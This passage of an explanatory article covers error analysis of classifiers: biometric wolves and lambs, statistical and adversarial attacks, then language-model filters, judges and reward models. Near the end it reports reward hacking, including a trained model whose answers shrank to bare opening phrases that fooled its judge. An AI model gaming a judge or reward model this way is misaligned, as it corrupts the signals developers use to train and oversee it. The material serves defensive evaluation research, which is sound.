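| The accomplice | The highest *pᵢⱼ* for victim *j* |
| Both | The highest *pᵢⱼ* of all |

In Eberz's single-session eye-tracking data, the average was about 7% and the highest value was 100%, because 2% of pairs passed every check.

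Suppose 2% of pairs also always pass in an office where the victim has 30 colleagues. There is a 2% chance that a randomly chosen colleague can pass as her. If the pairs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 can is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Someone who could find out which colleague to recruit would therefore be more than 20 times as likely to succeed as someone who had to guess.

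The independence assumption matters because the same share of passing pairs can put very different numbers of people at risk. The 31 people form 930 attacker-victim pairs, of which about 19 (2%) always pass. If all 19 have the same victim, a lamb, only one person in 31 (3%) is at risk, but if all 19 have the same attacker, a wolf, 19 people (61%) are at risk. An operator therefore needs to know how the pairs are arranged as well as how many there are.

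Experiments with imitators illustrate how an attacker can benefit from choosing a skilled accomplice. *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks* (Habib, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers searched 201 candidates for people who could imitate other voices. The nine they found got past the system 33% of the time. In another study, 84 people practised copying the way others typed, and 14 of the best succeeded 99% of the time.

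An attacker who doesn't care whose account he enters doesn't need systematic errors, because he can try many accounts. Suppose an online service just meets NIST's limit of one false match in 10,000 and allows five attempts per account. Five independent attempts on each of a million accounts would open about 500 of them, even if the errors were spread evenly. Recurring errors therefore matter most when the attacker wants a particular victim or has to pass many checks in a row.

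### Attacks that use what people have in common

Researchers have also exploited similarities between people without recruiting anyone. A statistical attack uses other people's data to estimate what behaviour a system is likely to accept from the victim, so the attacker needs no recording of the victim. In a 2011 experiment with typing data from more than 3,000 people, such an attack succeeded on the first guess for about 5% to 30% of users.

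Habib and colleagues developed a stronger attack and tested it on five biometrics. They prepared it with data from half of the people in each dataset, attacked the other half, and then swapped the halves. On average, it succeeded against 37% of victims at the first attempt and 67% by the fifth, compared with 19% and 49% for the next best attack. The results for one type of classifier, a support vector machine, allow a comparison with ordinary impostors:

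| Biometric | Equal error rate (EER) | Victims passed at first attempt | Victims passed by fifth attempt | Expected from five ordinary attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 23% | 43% | 92% | 73% |
| Typing | 7% | 14% | 52% | 30% |
| Mouse | 29% | 92% | 100% | 82% |
| Gait | 11% | 31% | 61% | 44% |
| Voice | 3% | 9% | 30% | 14% |

The last column assumes that ordinary attempts are independent and that each succeeds at the EER. If some victims are easier to impersonate than others, ordinary impostors would get past fewer victims than the column shows, so the comparison probably understates the attack's advantage.

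On the first attempt, the attack succeeded roughly two to three times as often as an ordinary impostor. With touch and mouse input, five ordinary attempts would succeed against most victims, so much of the attack's later success reflects inaccurate classifiers. Voice is more worrying because the attack had succeeded against 52% of victims by the tenth attempt, twice the 26% expected from ordinary attempts, even though its equal error rate (EER) was only 3%. The datasets had between 51 and 118 people, so many of these percentages are uncertain by 5 to 14 points.

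Habib and colleagues attribute the differences between biometrics to how much people's behaviour overlaps. Touch and mouse input had the most overlap and were the easiest to attack. A victim whose behaviour is close to the average is similar to a lamb, although the study didn't test whether ordinary colleagues could also pass as these victims. Habib and colleagues argue that the EER cannot measure resistance to such attacks, and that the metrics from *Evaluating behavioral biometrics* and from Sugrim and colleagues were not designed to. They would prefer researchers to report the share of victims an attacker has successfully impersonated after each number of attempts.

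The attacker needs the victim's password, knowledge of which features the system uses and the ability to submit data to it repeatedly. Limiting attempts would therefore help, and Habib and colleagues also built a detector that compares consecutive samples. On average, it detected 94% of test attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of users' own samples. But it needs at least two samples, so it cannot protect users whom the attacker can impersonate on the first attempt. Habib and colleagues suggest identifying these users in advance and not relying on that biometric for them, much as websites refuse common passwords.

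Some systems seem to resist statistical attacks. Habib and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Acar and colleagues of a system that combined typing with motion data from a smartwatch. The system accepted an earlier kind of statistical attack 2% to 7.8% of the time, no more often than it accepted people who made no effort to imitate anyone (2.5% to 11%). Nobody appears to have tried the stronger attack on that system.

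#### "Master" fingerprints and faces

Habib and colleagues left out fingerprints and faces because they consider them more distinctive. Researchers disagree about whether a single fingerprint or face could pass as many different people.

A phone's fingerprint sensor may be too small to capture a whole finger, so the phone stores several partial prints and accepts a match with any of them, which makes false matches more likely. If each of 12 stored prints had an independent 0.1% chance of a false match, the phone's overall rate would be about 1.2%. In 2017, Roy, Memon and Ross reported that some partial prints, which they called MasterPrints, matched many people by chance.

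Shmelkin, Wolf and Friedlander reported in 2021 that fewer than ten artificial faces could match over 40% of the people in a well-known collection of photographs, a result they obtained with three recognition systems. A year later, Terhörst and colleagues tested such faces on newer systems and larger collections and found that they generalised poorly. The faces did about as well as ordinary impostors against systems other than the one used to create them.

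That result makes the prediction condition decisive. An attacker who doesn't know which system he is attacking, or has no copy of it, would gain little from a master face. The result is less reassuring when thousands of companies use the same version of a product, because an attacker may be able to get a copy.

### Does any error matter once an attacker searches for it?

The evidence so far concerns attackers who exploit resemblances between people, but an attacker who can alter an input freely may not need a resemblance. A deterministic classifier makes the same mistake every time it receives exactly the same input, so anyone who finds a chance error can repeat it. An analyst who sets aside isolated errors as random may therefore be ignoring the ones an attacker will look for.

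Research on adversarial examples supports this objection. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects these deliberately caused errors with the mistakes classifiers make on randomly distorted images.

Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every number in an image, and a classifier gets a share *μ* of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between the classes is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

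*d* = −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

where Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the point below which a share *μ* of the standard normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is about −2.33. With *σ* at 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 away. In a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, the noise moves a typical copy by 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. An error exists more than 20 times closer to the original than the typical noisy copy.

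Random noise spreads its changes over thousands of directions, most of which don't affect the decision, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one that does. Lowering the error rate under noise therefore helps little against an attacker. If the classifier made one error in a million noisy copies instead of one in a hundred, the nearest error would be only about twice as far away, at a distance of 0.48.

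Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distances in several image classifiers quite well, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. It shows that, for a given error rate under noise, at least half of the noisy copies lie within *d* of an error, and that a flat boundary is the best case. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, and the evidence for the original images is experimental.

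Ford and colleagues conclude that a classifier that makes errors on randomly corrupted images is not secure. They also recommend testing proposed defences with noise as a quick check. Several published defences that later proved ineffective had also failed to reduce errors under noise, so this test could have exposed them.

The link has exceptions. One classifier of handwritten digits became more resistant to small deliberate changes without improving under noise. Training another classifier on adversarial examples lowered its accuracy on images with very poor contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. A defence against one kind of change can therefore make a classifier fail on another, and in this case only a test that included images with poor contrast would reveal the failure.

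Later work also suggests that natural and adversarial errors occur in different places. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors tended to lie close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When they allowed only alterations that produced images natural to the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained resembled ordinary errors on difficult images.

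The objection is therefore strongest for attackers with precise control over the input. Natural errors are a good guide to what someone can exploit if he can present only his own face or walk, but a poor one if he can change individual pixels, because an exploitable error may lie right next to an image that the classifier gets right. The 90% comes from a single artificial task and may be quite different for photographs. Regardless of the exact figure, an analyst should establish what the attacker can change before dismissing an error as random.

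### Why a clean error analysis does not prove security

Finding no repeated errors does not prove that a system is secure, because nobody in the test data was trying to defeat it. Biggio and colleagues compared eight versions of a spam filter, built with two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes. The versions performed almost equally well on ordinary email, but their performance fell at very different rates under a simulated attacker who knew the filter and could change a limited number of words in each message. One version clearly held up best, but all the spam got through every version once the attacker could change enough words, between 30 and 50 depending on the version.

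An error analysis can show that a system is insecure, since one pair that always passes may be enough. To argue that a system is secure, the operator also has to test it against people who are trying to get in, and the result holds only for attackers with knowledge and abilities similar to theirs.

### Four findings and what to do about them

Suppose a company with 200 employees uses voice recognition when somebody phones to reset a password. The average FAR is 1% and the average false reject rate (FRR) is 4%. An analyst finds four concentrations of errors (all the numbers are invented):

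| Finding | Deciding condition | Exploitable? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system seems to accept 12 employees as somebody else every time | Recurrence: the errors disappear once the labels are correct | No, unless the live system has the same mix-up | Check the live system today |
| The system rejects nine factory workers 40% of the time | Gain: an intruder gets nothing from the rejections | No, if the alternative login is secure | Repair soon, because the workers suffer |
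| Thirty colleagues can pass as one payroll clerk | All five hold | Yes | Protect her account today |
| One technician can pass as 40 colleagues | Prediction: nobody outside the analysis knows yet | Yes, as soon as someone finds out | Protect the most valuable accounts, then retrain |

A blind review shows that the errors for the 12 employees come from wrong labels. Someone swapped the recordings within six pairs of them, so the test counted correct decisions as false accepts. The mistake is harmless in the test set, where the analyst corrects the labels and recalculates the average. But if the same swap affected the templates in the live system, it would be a serious flaw, because each of the 12 could reset another person's password.

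The nine factory workers call from beside loud machines. The rejections recur on another day but stop when the workers call from a quiet room. Anyone could predict these errors, but an intruder gains nothing from them. The company can give these workers another way to reset their passwords. But if the help desk asks only for a date of birth, an intruder who knows a worker's date of birth can claim to be calling from the factory floor and get that worker's password reset.

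The payroll clerk is a lamb, and her case is the most urgent. The 30 colleagues pass as her again on new trials. A colleague who knew only that she handles payroll would have a 15% chance of being able to pass as her, 15 times the average FAR. Among any five colleagues, there is about a 56% chance that at least one could. With her password, an intruder could redirect salaries. The company should immediately require a second check for her account. It can then record a new template or set a stricter threshold for her, and repeat the trials with the same 30 colleagues. The analyst should also check that a stricter threshold doesn't lock her out.

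The technician is a wolf. He probably doesn't know that he can pass as 40 colleagues, but he could discover it by accident and then choose the most valuable of their accounts. A stricter threshold for one colleague would leave the other 39 exposed. If the system learns from examples of people it should reject, the company can add his recordings as such examples for everyone else. That would not stop an outsider with a similar voice, so the most valuable accounts need a second check as well. After retraining, the analyst has to test all 200 employees again, since a different wolf may appear. The company should keep the technician's name confidential, because he has done nothing wrong and anyone who learned it would know whom to recruit.

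## How does the method work on language models used as classifiers?

Language models now do much of the classifying that used to need a specially trained program. A content filter reads a post or a request and decides whether it breaks a policy. A judge grades another model's answers, one at a time or by picking the better of two. A reward model also scores answers, but developers use its scores to train the model that wrote them. All three make false accepts and false rejects, so most of the methods described so far still apply. The main difference is that a language model may give different verdicts on identical inputs.

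A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, but small differences in how a server does the calculation can still change the result. So if a language model used as a filter blocks a harmless comment once, that doesn't show it would block the comment every time.

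### Separating bad luck from items that keep failing

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score on a test item into two parts:

Var(*s*) = Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]

Here *s* is the score on a randomly chosen item, *x* is that item's average score over many repetitions, and *σ*² is the variance between repetitions. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this is the same calculation as for impostors who pass some of their checks, with the item as the unit. If a tester collects *K* verdicts on each of *n* items, the variance of the overall average is

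(Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]/*K*) / *n*

Miller gives an example in which the items' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each item twice instead of once then lowers the variance by a third, and asking four times halves it. Repetition can't lower it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items.

To estimate the two parts, an analyst has to allow for the luck that remains in each item's observed average. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, provides the correction. Let *p̂* be the share of wrong verdicts on an item and *W* the average of *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) over all items. Then

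variance within items = *W* × *K*/(*K* − 1)

variance between items = Var(*p̂*) − *W*/(*K* − 1)

Suppose a filter judges ten harmless comments five times each (the numbers are invented):

| Comment | Wrong verdicts out of 5 | *p̂* | *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 to 10 | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

The error rate is 20%, *W* is 0.032 and Var(*p̂*) is 0.128. The variance is therefore 0.04 within items and 0.12 between items, so three quarters of the total comes from differences between comments. Taking a majority vote over many runs would probably make the filter classify comment 3 correctly, but it would also make the filter block comment 2 every time, and the error rate would still be 20%.

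The correction matters most when *K* is small. When Wang compared two models on mathematics problems with five answers per problem, the uncorrected estimate of the variance between items was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 problems. Wang also found that variation between repetitions often causes more of the noise than the choice of items. This may not hold for filters or judges, because all of his data come from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and programming.

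Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the noise. A model that is right 60% of the time on one item and 40% on another may become always right on the first and always wrong on the second. In his example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly, this triples the variance between items. Lowering the temperature would also mislead an error analysis, because an occasional error would recur in every run. The analyst should test the system at the temperature its users will get. If the verdict is a single word, the analyst can often read the model's probability for that word directly instead of repeating the question.

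### How often do verdicts change?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that task. The median rate across tasks was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, because most of the differing verdicts came from a minority of tasks. For each model, eight of the 29 tasks had a rate above 20%.

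These figures probably overstate the instability of everyday judging. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were about equally good and shuffled their order between trials, so a model that tends to pick the first answer would also appear to change its verdict. A changed verdict isn't necessarily an error, since the two answers may be equally good. On average, a majority vote of 11 trials had a 95% probability of matching the vote of all 50, which gives a rough idea of how many repetitions are useful.

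*Rating Roulette* (2025) found even less stability on MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found much more stability in five "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Four of them made the same choice in both runs on all 50 items, and the fifth did so on 96%. The probabilities still varied slightly. For a model called Jev, they changed by 0.014 on average and 0.07 at most, which could reverse a verdict close to the threshold.

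Content filters can also be very consistent between runs. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran filters five times on the same prompts, mostly at temperature 0. One filter detected 87.6% of 1,100 harmful prompts, and that figure varied by about 0.1 percentage points between runs. If every prompt had the same 12.4% chance of being missed in each run, the figure would vary by about one percentage point, so the filter must have missed almost the same prompts every time. Anyone who found one of those prompts could probably use it again.

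Small variations in scores can affect a ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated grading changed average scores by about as much as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

### Errors that more repetitions cannot reveal

A language model used as a judge can give the same wrong answer every time, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures agreement with human ratings separately from agreement between the judge's own runs. An analyst needs both measurements, the first to identify errors and the second to see whether they recur.

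Asking other models is of limited help in finding errors, because they often make the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models with three inexpensive language models from different companies on 5,003 gradings. On the errors about which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these errors.

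Part of the overlap may come from the human labels. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the labels, which could mean that the judges share a bias or that the labels are unreliable. Unlike another vote by similar models, a blind review by people could help to distinguish these explanations.

In other tasks, the choice of judge makes a large difference. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed ratings of whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Differences between the three judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated ratings by the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions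 would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Adding two more versions and eight repetitions would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

This doesn't contradict Rao and Callison-Burch, because averaging over judges cancels differences in strictness but not the errors the judges share. Differences between repetitions almost average out in the overall score, so their small share there doesn't mean that every verdict was stable. For single answers, the variance between repetitions was about 30 times as high for sex crimes as for specialised advice. An analyst investigating particular answers therefore needs this variance for each topic.

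### Which writers do filters and judges keep getting wrong?

Errors on text may cluster by author, dialect, language, topic or phrasing. The wording of the instructions can also matter. In Yagubyan's study, switching to an equivalent set of instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. For moderation, it is also useful to group errors by the rule that a model applies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on the social network Bluesky's rules. The models usually gave the same label, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. One model often labeled posts rude that another labeled safe.

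The best-known example involves dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this from human labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Many predictions that counted as correct therefore probably matched mistaken labels, and accuracy measured against those labels would have hidden the problem.

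*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in reward models, using matching texts in African American English and mainstream English. The models' scores matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on the African American English texts, and the models frequently scored the mainstream version higher. This is a different task from detecting hate speech, so the result doesn't show whether current filters still make the errors found in 2019.

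AI-text detectors have mistaken writing by people using a second language for AI output. In 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English test by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren. All seven misclassified the same 18 essays. If their errors had been unrelated, all seven would have misclassified about three essays at most, given that average error rate.

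The researchers then tested whether limited vocabulary was causing the errors. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average error rate fell to 12%. The two groups of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so comparing the groups could not have established the cause on its own.

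Those results are out of date for newer detectors. Emi and Spero of Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, reported in 2024 that it was not biased against non-native writers, though the company was testing its own product. They search for human texts that the detector wrongly flags, generate similar AI texts and train the detector on both, which is a sensible way to fix a repeated error.

Language models that grade essays may also be too harsh on learners. Rao and Callison-Burch included essays by people learning English, which humans had rated on several scales. The three language models matched the human label in only 14%, 15% and 30% of cases, while individual human raters matched the other raters' average 51% of the time. Jev and the language models gave lower scores than the human raters on six of the seven datasets with graded scales.

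However, 46.8% of the essay labels lay halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, so a judge that chose the lower level counted as wrong. The study also didn't compare the results with native speakers' essays, so it doesn't show a bias against learners. But the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, matched 47% of the labels, so the task is possible for a model.

### Coding failures by hand

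When nobody knows which groups to compare, developers often start by reading. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a procedure that comes from qualitative social research, and recommend starting with about 100 recorded interactions. It has five steps:

1. Read a sample of failures and write a short note on what went wrong in each, without using a fixed list of causes. Researchers call this open coding.
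2. Merge similar notes into categories and write a definition for each.
3. Apply the definitions to the whole sample and count the cases in each category.
4. Build a test for each common category. It can be an ordinary program if a simple rule is enough, or a judge that answers yes or no.
5. Compare the test's verdicts with human labels on new cases.

For example, an analyst might read 100 harmless comments that a filter blocked and write notes such as "quotes an insult to complain about it" and "reports abuse by someone else". Both could go into a category called "mentions abuse without committing it". The analyst would then collect new comments of this kind, blocked or not, and measure how often the filter blocks them. An analyst who left out the comments that the filter correctly allowed would repeat the mistake of the experts who studied only BiDAF's wrong answers.

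A sample of 100 failures shows the common problems but easily misses rare ones. A category that makes up 1% of all failures has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. The ranking of small categories is also unreliable. If ten of the 100 failures belong to one category, its true share could easily be between 5% and 18%, so it may not be more common than a category with six failures.

To check whether the categories are clear, two people can code the same cases independently. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

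*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each coder assigns 10% of the cases to a category, and they agree on 90% of the cases. Two coders who each picked 10% at random would agree 82% of the time, so *κ* is only 0.44.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement. It sorts failures in systems where several language models work together into 14 types, with a *κ* of 0.88. The team reached that figure after discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions, so it shows that trained coders can apply a finished list consistently, but not that another team would come up with the same list.

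Creating the categories is probably much less reliable. Experts in Wu and colleagues' study disagreed about which errors fitted a published description, and students in Johnson and colleagues' study often disagreed about what a group of images had in common. Categories from open coding are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test in the last two steps.

### Finding the rest of a slice with few labels

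Once an analyst has found a few errors that seem to belong together, finding more by hand can take a long time. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a program choose which cases a person reviews. In the paper's example, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is further north than London. The program might next suggest a question about Ulaanbaatar and Paris, and a person would confirm whether the model makes the same kind of mistake.

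The program learns to predict whether a case belongs to the slice. A person then labels the cases with the least certain predictions, and the program is retrained with those labels. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a public collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They represented each comment by the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1. For the slice of comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", the best version predicted whether a comment belonged with 85.8% accuracy, using 250 of a possible 12,504 labels (2%).

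Choosing uncertain cases to label worked better than choosing cases at random or for variety. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels even with a simple classifier, but the "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved with the same classifier below 1,000 labels. This is probably because comments about an identity share words, whereas people disagree with comments on all sorts of topics.

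The results are promising for reducing the number of labels needed, but they don't show that the method finds unknown errors. People had defined all the slices beforehand, and the study doesn't report error rates showing that a toxicity classifier does worse on them. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how large a slice is. If 14.2% of comments belonged to a slice, always answering "no" would be 85.8% accurate. An analyst would need to know how many of the slice's members the program finds and how many of its suggestions are correct.

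### Choosing what to test again after a change

A language model product can change whenever its developers edit the instructions or switch to a new model. Running every test again costs money, and a better average score can hide new errors. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses slices to decide which tests to run first. The paper applies this method to a program that repairs software with a language model, using the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later criticised that benchmark for its faulty tests.

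CASPER starts with records of how the old version worked on each problem and describes each record by ten numbers, such as the share of steps spent on testing. A search algorithm then groups the problems into slices of about 5 to 19, looking for slices whose records are similar and whose problems the old version mostly solved or mostly failed. After a change, CASPER runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely it is that the new version does worse on them.

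The results show why the average is not enough:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model from another company | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New model from the same company | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

After the second change of instructions, the program solved many more problems, yet it did worse on a fifth of the slices. CASPER scored 8% to 49% better than random ordering on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear. The gain was 8% to 34% with one problem per slice and 37% to 46% with four, but running four per slice meant running about 40% of all the problems. Muse and colleagues report the best of 12 versions of their ranking for each dataset, so a team that had to choose a version in advance might gain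 less.

Some of the worsened slices may be due to chance. A slice counts as worse if even one more problem fails, and CASPER is designed to form slices that the old version mostly solved or mostly failed to solve. If the old version solved every problem in a slice, the new one can only match it or do worse. A second run of the old version would also produce "worsened" slices if its results varied. Muse and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit this variation, but a second run would show how many worsened slices to expect from chance alone.

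Nobody seems to have tested CASPER on a content filter or a judge. Much of the approach could apply to these classifiers, but the ten measurements would have to change because a filter that gives a one-word verdict leaves no record of its steps.

### Why a reward model's rare errors become common

In an ordinary test, the share of inputs that trigger a particular error stays the same. When a reward model is used to train another model, that share changes because training makes highly scored answers more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the model being trained will produce more of it, which exposes the error without an attacker having to search for it.

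A common form of training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The size of the penalty is set by a number *β*. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward/*β*)

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model mistakes for a strength, so that it scores one point more than all the others. The share of flawed answers after training then depends on the penalty:

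| *β* | Flawed answers before training | Flawed answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 96% |

A test on the original model's answers would have found the reward model wrong in only 0.1% of cases.

The effect also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a reward model gives one point for every answer it accepts. On an easy problem, the model being scored may write a correct answer half the time and a wrong answer that passes 0.5% of the time, so 99% of the rewards go to correct answers. If it writes a correct answer to a difficult problem only 0.1% of the time, and a wrong answer that passes still 0.5% of the time, five out of six rewards go to wrong answers. An error analysis should therefore count reward errors on difficult problems separately.

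Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this process in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected or trained answers to please a small one. Its scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the curve

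*d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

where *d* measures the distance from the original model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and any further optimisation makes the answers worse.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a model using rewards from a second language model, the judge, which compared the first model's answers with reference solutions. The judge sometimes accepted an answer that contained only an opening phrase, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of little more than such openings. The researchers then trained a new judge on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 openings labelled as wrong, and it almost never accepted such openings as answers.

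Slices can reveal some of these weaknesses before training starts. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and varies their style. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports the accuracy of four decision models:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 87.6% | 85.3% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
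| Perplexity's Decider | 90.1% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 82.3% |
| DReX-Max | 93.3% | 88.9% | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| d1-ultra | 92.4% | 89.4% | 82.1% | 88.0% |

Jev and the Decider have similar average scores, but the Decider does better than Jev when the correct answer has the more impressive style and worse when the wrong answer does. If a developer used the Decider as a reward model, it would probably push the model being trained more strongly towards long, heavily formatted answers than Jev would.

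An analysis done before training can't cover answers that the other model only starts writing later. Developers therefore have to repeat the analysis on new answers during training and have people read some of the highest-scoring ones. Using a second model to check the first is cheaper, but Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that it would often approve the same wrong answers.
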